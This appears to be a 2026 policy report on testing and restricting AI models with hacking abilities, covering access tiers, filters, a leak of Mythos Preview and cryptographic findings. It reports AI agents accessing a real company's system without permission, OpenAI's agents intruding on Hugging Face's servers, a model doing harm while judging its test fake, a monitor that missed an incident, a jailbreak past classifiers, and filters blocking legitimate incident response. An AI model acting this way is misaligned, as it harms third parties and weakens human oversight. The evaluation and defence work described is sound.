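It is hard to test whether a model will mistake a real system for a simulation, because the test is itself a simulation. When Anthropic recreated a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in about three quarters of the runs in which it did serious harm. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Its high rate of harmful actions doesn't show how often it would do the same to a real company, because it was right to think that the exercise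 was fake and because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. AISI has the same difficulty with Astra, which often considered whether its exercises were simulated. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much this affected Astra's actions.

Anthropic learned more by replaying the Opus 4.7 incident and changing one clue at a time. Without changes, the model interacted with the real company's system in 69% of reruns. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years lowered the rate only to 67%. A notice on the system forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and in most of those runs the model only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. Since the model's mistake concerned permission, evaluators should test separately whether a model can tell what is real and whether it checks what it is allowed to do.

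### Mythos Preview's scores and its practical value

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview's test scores with what early users had found. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and placed the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were using results from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Several older benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference.

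Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, where the evidence from tests and practice agreed. In Anthropic's own trials on real software, Mythos Preview often ran code of its choice on a target, which earlier models rarely did. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly much better than its predecessors at turning flaws into working attacks.

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Newly recorded severe flaws across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. But Anthropic's programme for early users offered up to $100 million in credits, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open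 models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on the code, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Curl is only one project, and an unusually difficult one, but the result is a useful check on a count of flaws that rose along with spending.

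Epoch AI thinks the main practical gain in finding flaws was probably that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. That saves people's time, but few benchmarks measure it. Benchmark scores therefore gave little idea of how much more a security team could achieve on a fixed budget, though they predicted the model's skill at exploitation fairly well. Measuring the team's gain would require running old and new models on the same code with the same budget and counting the hours people spend checking the results.

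### What only production can show

The most obvious difference between testing and production is scale. If customers' tasks resembled those in OpenAI's replay, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, even at Astra's low rate. Production also involves uses that no evaluator planned for. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and checks for factual errors in conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged. Because OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, the error rates don't measure how common the problems are in production.

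Attackers also adapt. A practice network gives the model one target, while a criminal can try thousands and attack the weakest. Fable 5's safeguards passed Anthropic's tests before release, but Amazon researchers soon found a way round them. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking largely as a hypothetical risk in 2025, but by 2026 cited real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups. Laboratory tests cannot establish how often such groups use a model or what they gain from it.

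Staged release provides some of this evidence while access is still limited. At launch, Astra refused to write code demonstrating an attack, and OpenAI planned to relax the safeguards for defenders over the following weeks under a trusted access scheme. Each step lets the developer compare its forecasts with reports from users working on real systems. But these users are mostly skilled defenders with permission to test their own software. Their reports can show whether a model finds flaws in well-tested code, but they provide little evidence of how much it would help a criminal.

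Monitoring covers many more users and can pick up rare events. OpenAI checks all external use in which Astra operates tools. But a low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor works. The Anthropic monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% after Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. Developers therefore need to test their monitors on known incidents before they use alert counts to estimate how often a model misbehaves.

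Unlike alert counts, incident reports can explain how a failure happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out why the model acted as it did. Such reports rarely show how common a failure is unless the company also publishes how many runs it searched and how it searched them.

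Evaluators can turn incidents into new tests. AISI based its simulated exercises for Astra on attacks that models had made on real open-source projects. Anthropic now includes three scenarios based on the summer's incidents in its standard testing before release. In one, a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. That is encouraging, but the scenario tests for a known failure, and OpenAI expects that future incidents may look different.

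## Who may use a model with offensive capabilities?

Once tests show that a model can break into computer systems, its developer has to decide who may use it and for what. Anthropic began with a closed list of about 50 organisations in April 2026, and by October it was taking applications from individual researchers. OpenAI let security professionals apply for access from the start. Both companies combine restrictions, because each restriction has gaps that the others have to cover.

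### How can a developer restrict use?

With a closed list, only organisations the developer picks get accounts. This keeps out anonymous criminals, but also every defender the developer didn't think of. The restriction works only as well as the chosen organisations and their suppliers guard their accounts, and in April some people used Mythos Preview without authorisation.

Under identity and purpose checks, anyone may apply for access but must show who they are and why they need the model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the company's rules as of early December. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm also needs proof of its standing, such as an accreditation or credit for finding a recently published flaw. These checks deter people who need to stay anonymous, but they can't identify a qualified tester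 with bad intentions. A thief can also take over an approved account, so Anthropic requires strong login protection and from 15 December will stop accepting long-lived access keys, even in the lowest tier.

A developer can also give approved users different permissions. All three of Anthropic's tiers include its Mythos models, and they differ in what the filters let through:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
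|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

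Access tiers limit the damage that one malicious user or stolen account can do. But the lower two tiers are hard to separate, because the surest way to check that a flaw is real is to exploit it. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

Filters examine requests and answers as they arrive, then block the risky ones or send them to a weaker model. Because filters also work on unvetted users, they make a general release possible. They can miss disguised requests, or attacks split into steps that each look like ordinary programming.

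Since August, Anthropic has also offered Mythos 5 through products that hide the model from the customer. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the customer gets a suggested patch or a security alert but can't ask for an exploit. This is a sensible way to reach a hospital that has no security researchers, but it doesn't fully prevent misuse, because a list of flaws is useful to an attacker too. The company's own scanning product is meant for code the customer owns, but a criminal could try submitting somebody else's.

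Monitoring can catch what a filter misses, especially an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days for this purpose. But monitoring may reveal an attack only after it has succeeded. Some customers are also exempt from data retention, and the exemption covers their internal work under the access programme.

Finally, the developer can withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to do so at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Withdrawal prevents further use, but the user keeps any flaws the model has already found and any exploits it has written.

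### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the closed list on 7 April. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic gave them usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens they sent and $125 per million they received. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

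The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

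Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75, or 14%.

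Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days allowed for a repair, some repairs had probably gone uncounted, and the reports were adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers rather than the paid staff a company can assign to its own code.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Power, water and healthcare were better represented than in April. But Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The expanded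 project had about 200 members, which is at most about one in a thousand of those who would probably need access.

The number of repairs has grown since May, but so has the backlog. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the open-source flaws found by any of its models. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws of every severity, and maintainers had released repairs for 629, or 12%. The May percentage covered only serious flaws, so we can't tell from the two figures whether the repair rate rose or fell. Of the reported flaws, 3,225 had gone straight to maintainers without an independent check. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through those firms. Anthropic says that it and its partners haven't reported many confirmed flaws because they lack the capacity.

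The security writer Bruce Schneier found the early results suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The tests by Epoch AI and others leave that last point less settled than he suggests, and Mythos Preview clearly did better in them at exploiting flaws. His complaint about missing details was fair. Anthropic now publishes a digital fingerprint of each open-source finding, so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the details, but the dashboard doesn't cover the 10,000 flaws that partners found in their own software.

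The security company VulnCheck examined the public ledger about five months into the project. It counted 202 repaired findings in 113 projects, fewer than had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates, and questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90% of checked findings were real. Both companies could be right, because Anthropic counts a real flaw as valid even if somebody else had already reported it. The share of valid findings is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the software has become. The number of repairs is a better one, though it doesn't show how many users have installed them. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, puts more emphasis on repairs, which are in short supply.

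### Claude Fable 5 for everyone

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. A week later, it said its new safeguards were strong enough and released Fable 5 publicly. Anthropic changed its judgement quickly, although it later said it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch.

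Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier finds one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported in the system card that, with the classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. The public got a better model for most work but little additional help with attacks.

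Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks. They found none, though Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. After Amazon's researchers found a narrower jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

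Many of those errors are deliberate, because Anthropic sets the filters to stop some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still hasn't reached anything dangerous. At launch, the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions. That average includes people using the model for emails or spreadsheets, so security staff presumably met the filters far more often.

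The arrangement has outlasted the export controls of June. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same division for the current versions, released on 9 November. Fable 5.2 is open to all, while organisations apply for Mythos 5.2. The price has dropped to $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, less than a third of what Project Glasswing members were due to pay for Mythos Preview. These members are moving to the Specialized tier.

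### OpenAI's access programme

OpenAI started its programme two months before Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced it as a pilot on 5 February, alongside stronger safeguards for ordinary users. In April, OpenAI added tiers that give users more powerful tools if they pass stricter identity checks, with GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's closed list. OpenAI was trying to make defensive tools widely available, while Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely.

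OpenAI released the next specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview on 7 May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). It intended most approved defenders to use ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, and gave the specialised model to a smaller, more thoroughly vetted group. Even for verified users, OpenAI still blocked activities including stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

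In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In August, it introduced the current two tiers of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Blue members use general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards, for defensive work that includes finding flaws and analysing malware. Red covers more advanced defence as well as offensive work. Alongside the tiers, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained for security tasks.

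The two companies' approaches have become much more alike. Both now offer the public a filtered model, place fewer restrictions on vetted defenders, and reserve offensive work for a smaller group.

### Who should choose the defenders?

Supporters of selective access argue that it gives defenders time. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, warned of a point when every ransomware group could find and exploit flaws at minimal cost. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that participants in Project Glasswing broadly agreed. They had reason to praise a project that had admitted them, but the Firefox repairs show that the time helped at least some of them.

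It is harder to say how much time they gained. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step practice network three months after Mythos Preview first did, though it was less reliable and far weaker at building exploits. The lead was therefore short, and slow repairs used up much of it.

Critics object to Anthropic and OpenAI deciding who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A security company with Mythos can offer its customers a capability that a rejected competitor can't. The competitor may have to buy that capability through an approved vendor, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model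 themselves.

Anthropic has answered part of this criticism by publishing its entry requirements. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can still apply for Red Team Access if it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. This excludes new firms without accreditation, however good their staff are. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but the rules list no way to appeal outside the company.

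Other criteria are harder for an applicant to predict. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capability, and the risk that a government could compel access. The company is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable for a hacking tool, but they could count against a hospital because of its country's laws, which it can't change, even though it needs protection from the same attackers as a hospital in California.

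The US government also takes part in reviewing every application for the Specialized tier and in choosing trusted partners under Executive Order 14409. Its actions can affect users who already have access. After its export-control directive in June, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and defenders lost their tools because of a dispute over a jailbreak they had no part in. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the resulting frustration in the security industry.

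A developer could defend a private list in April, when it had to act within weeks and nobody had better criteria. That defence weakens as the list becomes a permanent system. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be best placed to do this work in the medium term. Such a body could hear appeals and consider defenders outside the United States, but it would still need developers to supply their models.

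### When filters hinder the defender

Security staff who respond to a break-in need to understand the attacker's commands and malicious code quickly. If they paste this material into an AI model and ask what it does, a filter may block the request because it contains the same text that a criminal would submit. In July 2026, filters hindered Hugging Face's staff as they dealt with the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, which were running without such filters.

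Hugging Face's case shows that a filter's errors can do more than inconvenience users. While a programmer who gets a weaker answer can try again tomorrow, an incident responder may lose the hours in which they could still stop an intruder from reaching the next server. Sending the request to Opus 4.8 is better than refusing it, though that older model also has restrictions.

Trusted access solves part of the problem, since Anthropic's lowest tier covers incident response and malware analysis. But the target for approval is two days, about as long as OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Organisations therefore have to apply before they need access, and Anthropic warns that even approved users may find some permitted work blocked. Companies can prepare by testing their access on old malware samples and keeping an open-weight model on their own machines. An emergency procedure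 that gave verified victims temporary access within minutes would help those that hadn't prepared, although criminals would try to pose as victims.

### India's search for access

None of the 11 partners that Anthropic named in April was Indian. Indian officials sought controlled access to Mythos, with the testing hosted in India. Local hosting could have kept the results in the country, which matters because a list of unrepaired flaws in banks or power stations would help an attacker.

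Indian firms tested with Claude Opus 4.7 instead. This was worth doing, since customers of Anthropic's scanning product used the same model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But testing with Opus 4.7 could not show the firms what an attacker with Mythos might achieve. Mythos Preview built more than ten times as many working attacks in the original ExploitGym tests.

India's national cyber agency also planned its own sandbox, which would let Indian evaluators choose the targets, control the network and keep the records. It would not give them access to restricted models, so without an agreement with the developer they could test only with models that are on public sale or free to download.

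Indian defenders have more options now than they did in April. They can buy Fable 5.2, and they can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's access programme, whose published terms exclude no country by name. Those terms don't list approved members, so they don't show whether any Indian organisation has been accepted. They also don't provide for hosting tests in the applicant's country. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store their data in cloud infrastructure they control, which would meet part of the officials' concern. But an Indian team that wanted to use Mythos for an authorised attack on a power grid or an interbank transfer system would need the Specialized tier, and the US government would help review its application.

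## Does deeper testing spread the capabilities it measures?

Giving an Indian team access to Mythos would help it protect India's banks, but it would also create one more place from which the model could leak. Giving evaluators access poses the same problem. Testing puts the model in front of more people, often with fewer safeguards, though it doesn't give the model new abilities. It can also produce new material, such as better attack software and a list of unrepaired flaws.

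### Channels of diffusion

| What can spread | Tests that open the channel | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Tests on hardware the developer doesn't control | Run the evaluator's programs on the developer's servers | The developer has to build the connection, and the evaluator has to trust it |
| Accounts | Any remote test by outsiders | Logins tied to one person and device, with early expiry | Interrupted runs and more administration |
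| Reduced-safeguard versions | Tests of the most a model can do | A few named testers, full logs and access that ends with the test | Fewer people to notice mistakes |
| Elicitation methods | Tests with a purpose-built harness or extra training | Publish the score but withhold the harness | Outsiders can't reproduce the score, and defenders don't get the harness |
| Tasks and results | Benchmarks that anyone can download | Keep the newest tasks private | Outsiders can't judge whether the tasks are fair |
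| Newly found flaws | Tests on current, real software | Tell the maintainers first and publish after the repair | Maintainers' time, and users who don't know they are exposed |
| Staff knowledge | Long tests on the developer's premises | Confidentiality agreements, and teams that each see only part of the work | Evaluators can't freely compare companies or publish |

Stolen weights are the worst case because the developer can't get them back, whereas it can close a stolen account once it notices the theft. But evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights.

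Elicitation methods can spread an ability without anyone leaking a model. Booz Allen's harness enabled Claude Sonnet 5, which is on general sale, to rival Mythos. If the firm published the harness, anyone with a Sonnet account could try it, and restrictions on Mythos would not prevent that. Public tasks carry a similar risk. ExploitGym automatically checks whether an attack worked, so a developer can use it to train a model by rewarding each success.

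A list of software flaws is useful to a thief even without the model that found them. Fortune (2026) describes how AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed. Anthropic's figures from November imply that about 4,100 confirmed flaws in open-source software were still unreported. A thief who stole that list would not need Mythos to find the flaws and could build the attacks with a weaker model. Evaluators who test on real software should therefore collect only as many flaws as they and the maintainers can handle.

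Of the ways testing can spread capabilities, the knowledge staff take with them when they change jobs is the hardest to stop. Stopping it completely would do harm, because government institutes became competent partly by hiring people who had learned the work elsewhere.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a handful of unauthorised users reportedly gained access the same day. Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, according to The Next Web. The users belonged to a private Discord group that collects information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which leave little doubt that they had access.

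One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training start-up Mercor.

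Anthropic confirmed to AFP only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*). It said it had found no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The coverage did not identify the contractor, and Jungco (2026) described the full scope as unclear in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

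The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group still had access when Bloomberg published, two weeks after the launch, which suggests that Anthropic had not noticed or had not managed to cut off the group's access.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, said that a leak "was bound to happen" because about 40 companies had access, which he thought probably meant thousands of people. He also concluded that China must already have broken in. His first point is sound, but the evidence doesn't support the second. The hobbyist's access through an insider's login shows that the contractor's controls were weak, but it doesn't show that a foreign intelligence service used the same route. Still, it would be unwise to assume that such a service couldn't do what a chat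 group had done.

The incident is direct evidence that outside testing can spread access to a model, since the group gained access through a company hired to evaluate it. There is no public evidence that the group copied the weights. Anthropic still added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June.

### How small risks add up

Suppose 40 organisations have access to a model and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published a measured rate. If the organisations' risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With 150 organisations, it is about 78%. To keep it at 33%, each of the 150 would have to reduce its risk from 1% to about 0.27%.

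At the same 1% risk each, five evaluators would have a combined risk of about 5%. Adding a few evaluators therefore adds much less risk than adding a hundred customers. But an evaluator may have a version with fewer safeguards, so one leak could do more damage. After what happened in April, 1% also looks too low for a contractor.

Leak risks are not independent when organisations share a supplier. If all 40 organisations use the same contractor and each one's 1% risk comes entirely from it, the chance of any leak is only 1%, but a leak would expose all of them. If the contractor instead adds a 5% risk on top of their separate risks, the chance of at least one leak rises from 33% to about 36%. A shared supplier can make leaks rarer or more common, but in both cases it raises the chance of a leak that affects many organisations.

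In the April incident, information taken from Mercor reportedly helped the group find the model through a different company, so a leak at one supplier made a leak at another more likely. The contractor was also working for Anthropic itself, so anyone checking only the organisations on the access list would have missed the contractor. Developers need to track which suppliers can reach a model as well as which customers have accounts.

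### Does restriction only buy time?

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that models anyone can download are already extremely useful for various kinds of attack. If so, strictly controlling Mythos inconveniences defenders while attackers use other models.

In July 2026, the British testing institute AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones at hacking. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested on hacking, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On practice networks, it was nearly seven months behind. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A separate study estimated that an earlier model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind, according to a summary by Jack Clark relayed by 4o4-ai.

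A lead of a few months is significant in this field. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a lead of four to seven months could complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

The measured gap may not apply to Mythos Preview, which improved on earlier models by more than that trend predicted. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. Kimi K3, whose weights were due for release at the end of July, got through AISI's 32-step network soon after Mythos Preview did but remained far behind it at building exploits, so the size of the gap depends on the skill.

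The gap in months can also make defenders feel safer than they are. According to Ziegler of the security company XBOW, quoted by CyberScoop, cheap models can overtake a frontier model if given more time. At AISI's prices, one long run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra runs help if a model sometimes succeeds by luck, but they add little if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

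Open-weight models also have few working safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When these models catch up with Mythos, attackers will probably be able to use the same abilities without Mythos's filters.

Lawfare is right that restriction can't keep an ability scarce for long, but a few months' delay is justified if defenders can use it to finish something that keeps protecting them afterwards. Mozilla, for example, could repair Firefox and send the new version to its users, but a maker of industrial equipment may need years to replace what its customers have installed. The delay was much less useful for open-source software because repairs lagged far behind reports.

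The delay mainly harms defenders who don't have access. In August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital without access benefits from those months only if its suppliers use them to repair its software. A developer that restricts a model should therefore help pay for repairs and set a date for reviewing the restriction.

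This argument gives little reason to keep the model from evaluators. Evaluators are few, and without their results nobody can tell whether an open-weight model has matched the restricted one and made the restriction pointless.

### Cryptography: when the result is the danger

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps payments and messages private. If a test reveals a weakness in it, everyone who relies on the affected method may have to switch to another, which can take years, whereas a flaw in Firefox can be repaired by Mozilla alone. During those years, a thief who learns of the weakness could exploit it without the model that found it.

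Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. The decision to publish was easy because neither attack affected a system in production, so publication put nobody at immediate risk.

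The next results came closer to real systems. They concerned lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which underlie much of the new cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The main result is a quantum algorithm for lattices with a particular algebraic structure, the kind used in two American standards. For a fixed number of components, its running time grows as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component. Increasing n would therefore raise the standards' security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

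The standards instead keep n at 256 and add components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group that includes some of those cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, against the smallest versions. Earlier attacks needed fewer operations but were also far from feasible. The group expects the new attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to the new standards.

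Other findings remain secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the new standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They said they had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them. They did not name the affected cryptography and are withholding their own methods and the exact discovery dates.

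VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had also reported progress, though less. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The government had issued its own warning on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that American agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to the new standards faster and remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used elsewhere. It didn't say that anyone had broken those methods. The headline of *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went further than the agencies had, although the article acknowledged that no company had announced such a breakthrough. Such overstatement is likely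 when an urgent warning gives no details.

### Should the laboratories have paused?

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. By 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether all the companies had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

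On 8 December, the NSA disputed these reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The accounts could both be true, since an agency could ask for limits on one line of research without considering that slowing AI. No public document settles the question.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts limits on what researchers disclose but not on what they try to discover. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust cryptography because researchers have openly tried to break it for decades. Goldwasser also thinks nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

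The joint statement supports her second point. If two companies separately found weaknesses within months, a laboratory in another country may well do the same. A pause would leave less for spies to steal in future, but it would not erase what the companies had already found, and it could stop them from learning which systems most urgently need replacing.

Limiting the work to a small team is easier to defend, because the research continues while fewer people have the results. But a small, secretive team has fewer colleagues to catch its mistakes. Including a few independent cryptographers would help, as Anthropic did before publishing the lattice results.

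How long secrecy is useful depends on how fast people can switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, so a few more months of secrecy could help them considerably. The US government's deadlines for its most important systems are 2030 and 2031, and other federal systems have until 2035. A six-month delay helps little on that schedule unless it also prompts agencies to start sooner. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and switching methods won't protect what they have already copied.

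### What can outsiders still check?

| Policy | Example | What outsiders can check | What attackers don't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The restricted cryptography findings | Only whether public statements agree with each other | Methods and targets, unless someone steals or rediscovers them |
| Delayed publication | The lattice results | Selected reviewers check them first, and everyone can later | Everything, until the publication date |
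| Summary reporting | Scores on an evaluator's private tasks | Trends and differences between evaluators, but not the tasks or the scoring | The tasks and the attack methods |

Secrecy makes errors hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA's classified benchmark for this reason. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and outsiders can't judge whether those decisions were right. Similarly, because the cryptography findings are restricted, a bank knows that it should switch to the new standards but not which of its old systems is in the most danger.

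Delaying publication loses much less. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it against a weakened version of the scheme and checking whether it recovers the keys within hours. The lattice results are harder to check because no existing machine could run the main attack. A computer can check the steps of a formal proof, but cryptographers still have to confirm that the theorem means what it is intended to mean. They had two weeks before publication to start that work.

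A delay needs an end date, or it turns into secrecy. The companies could publish a digital fingerprint of each restricted finding, as Anthropic does for software flaws. A fingerprint doesn't show that a finding is correct, though, so independent reviewers would still need to see the details.

Summary reporting suits most hacking tests. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* combines results from private challenges with public benchmarks and observations of real attacks, so readers can check part of the evidence without seeing the private challenges. A second evaluator could run the same private tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish whether it got similar scores. This would take time and money, but it would check the scoring without giving every developer new training material.

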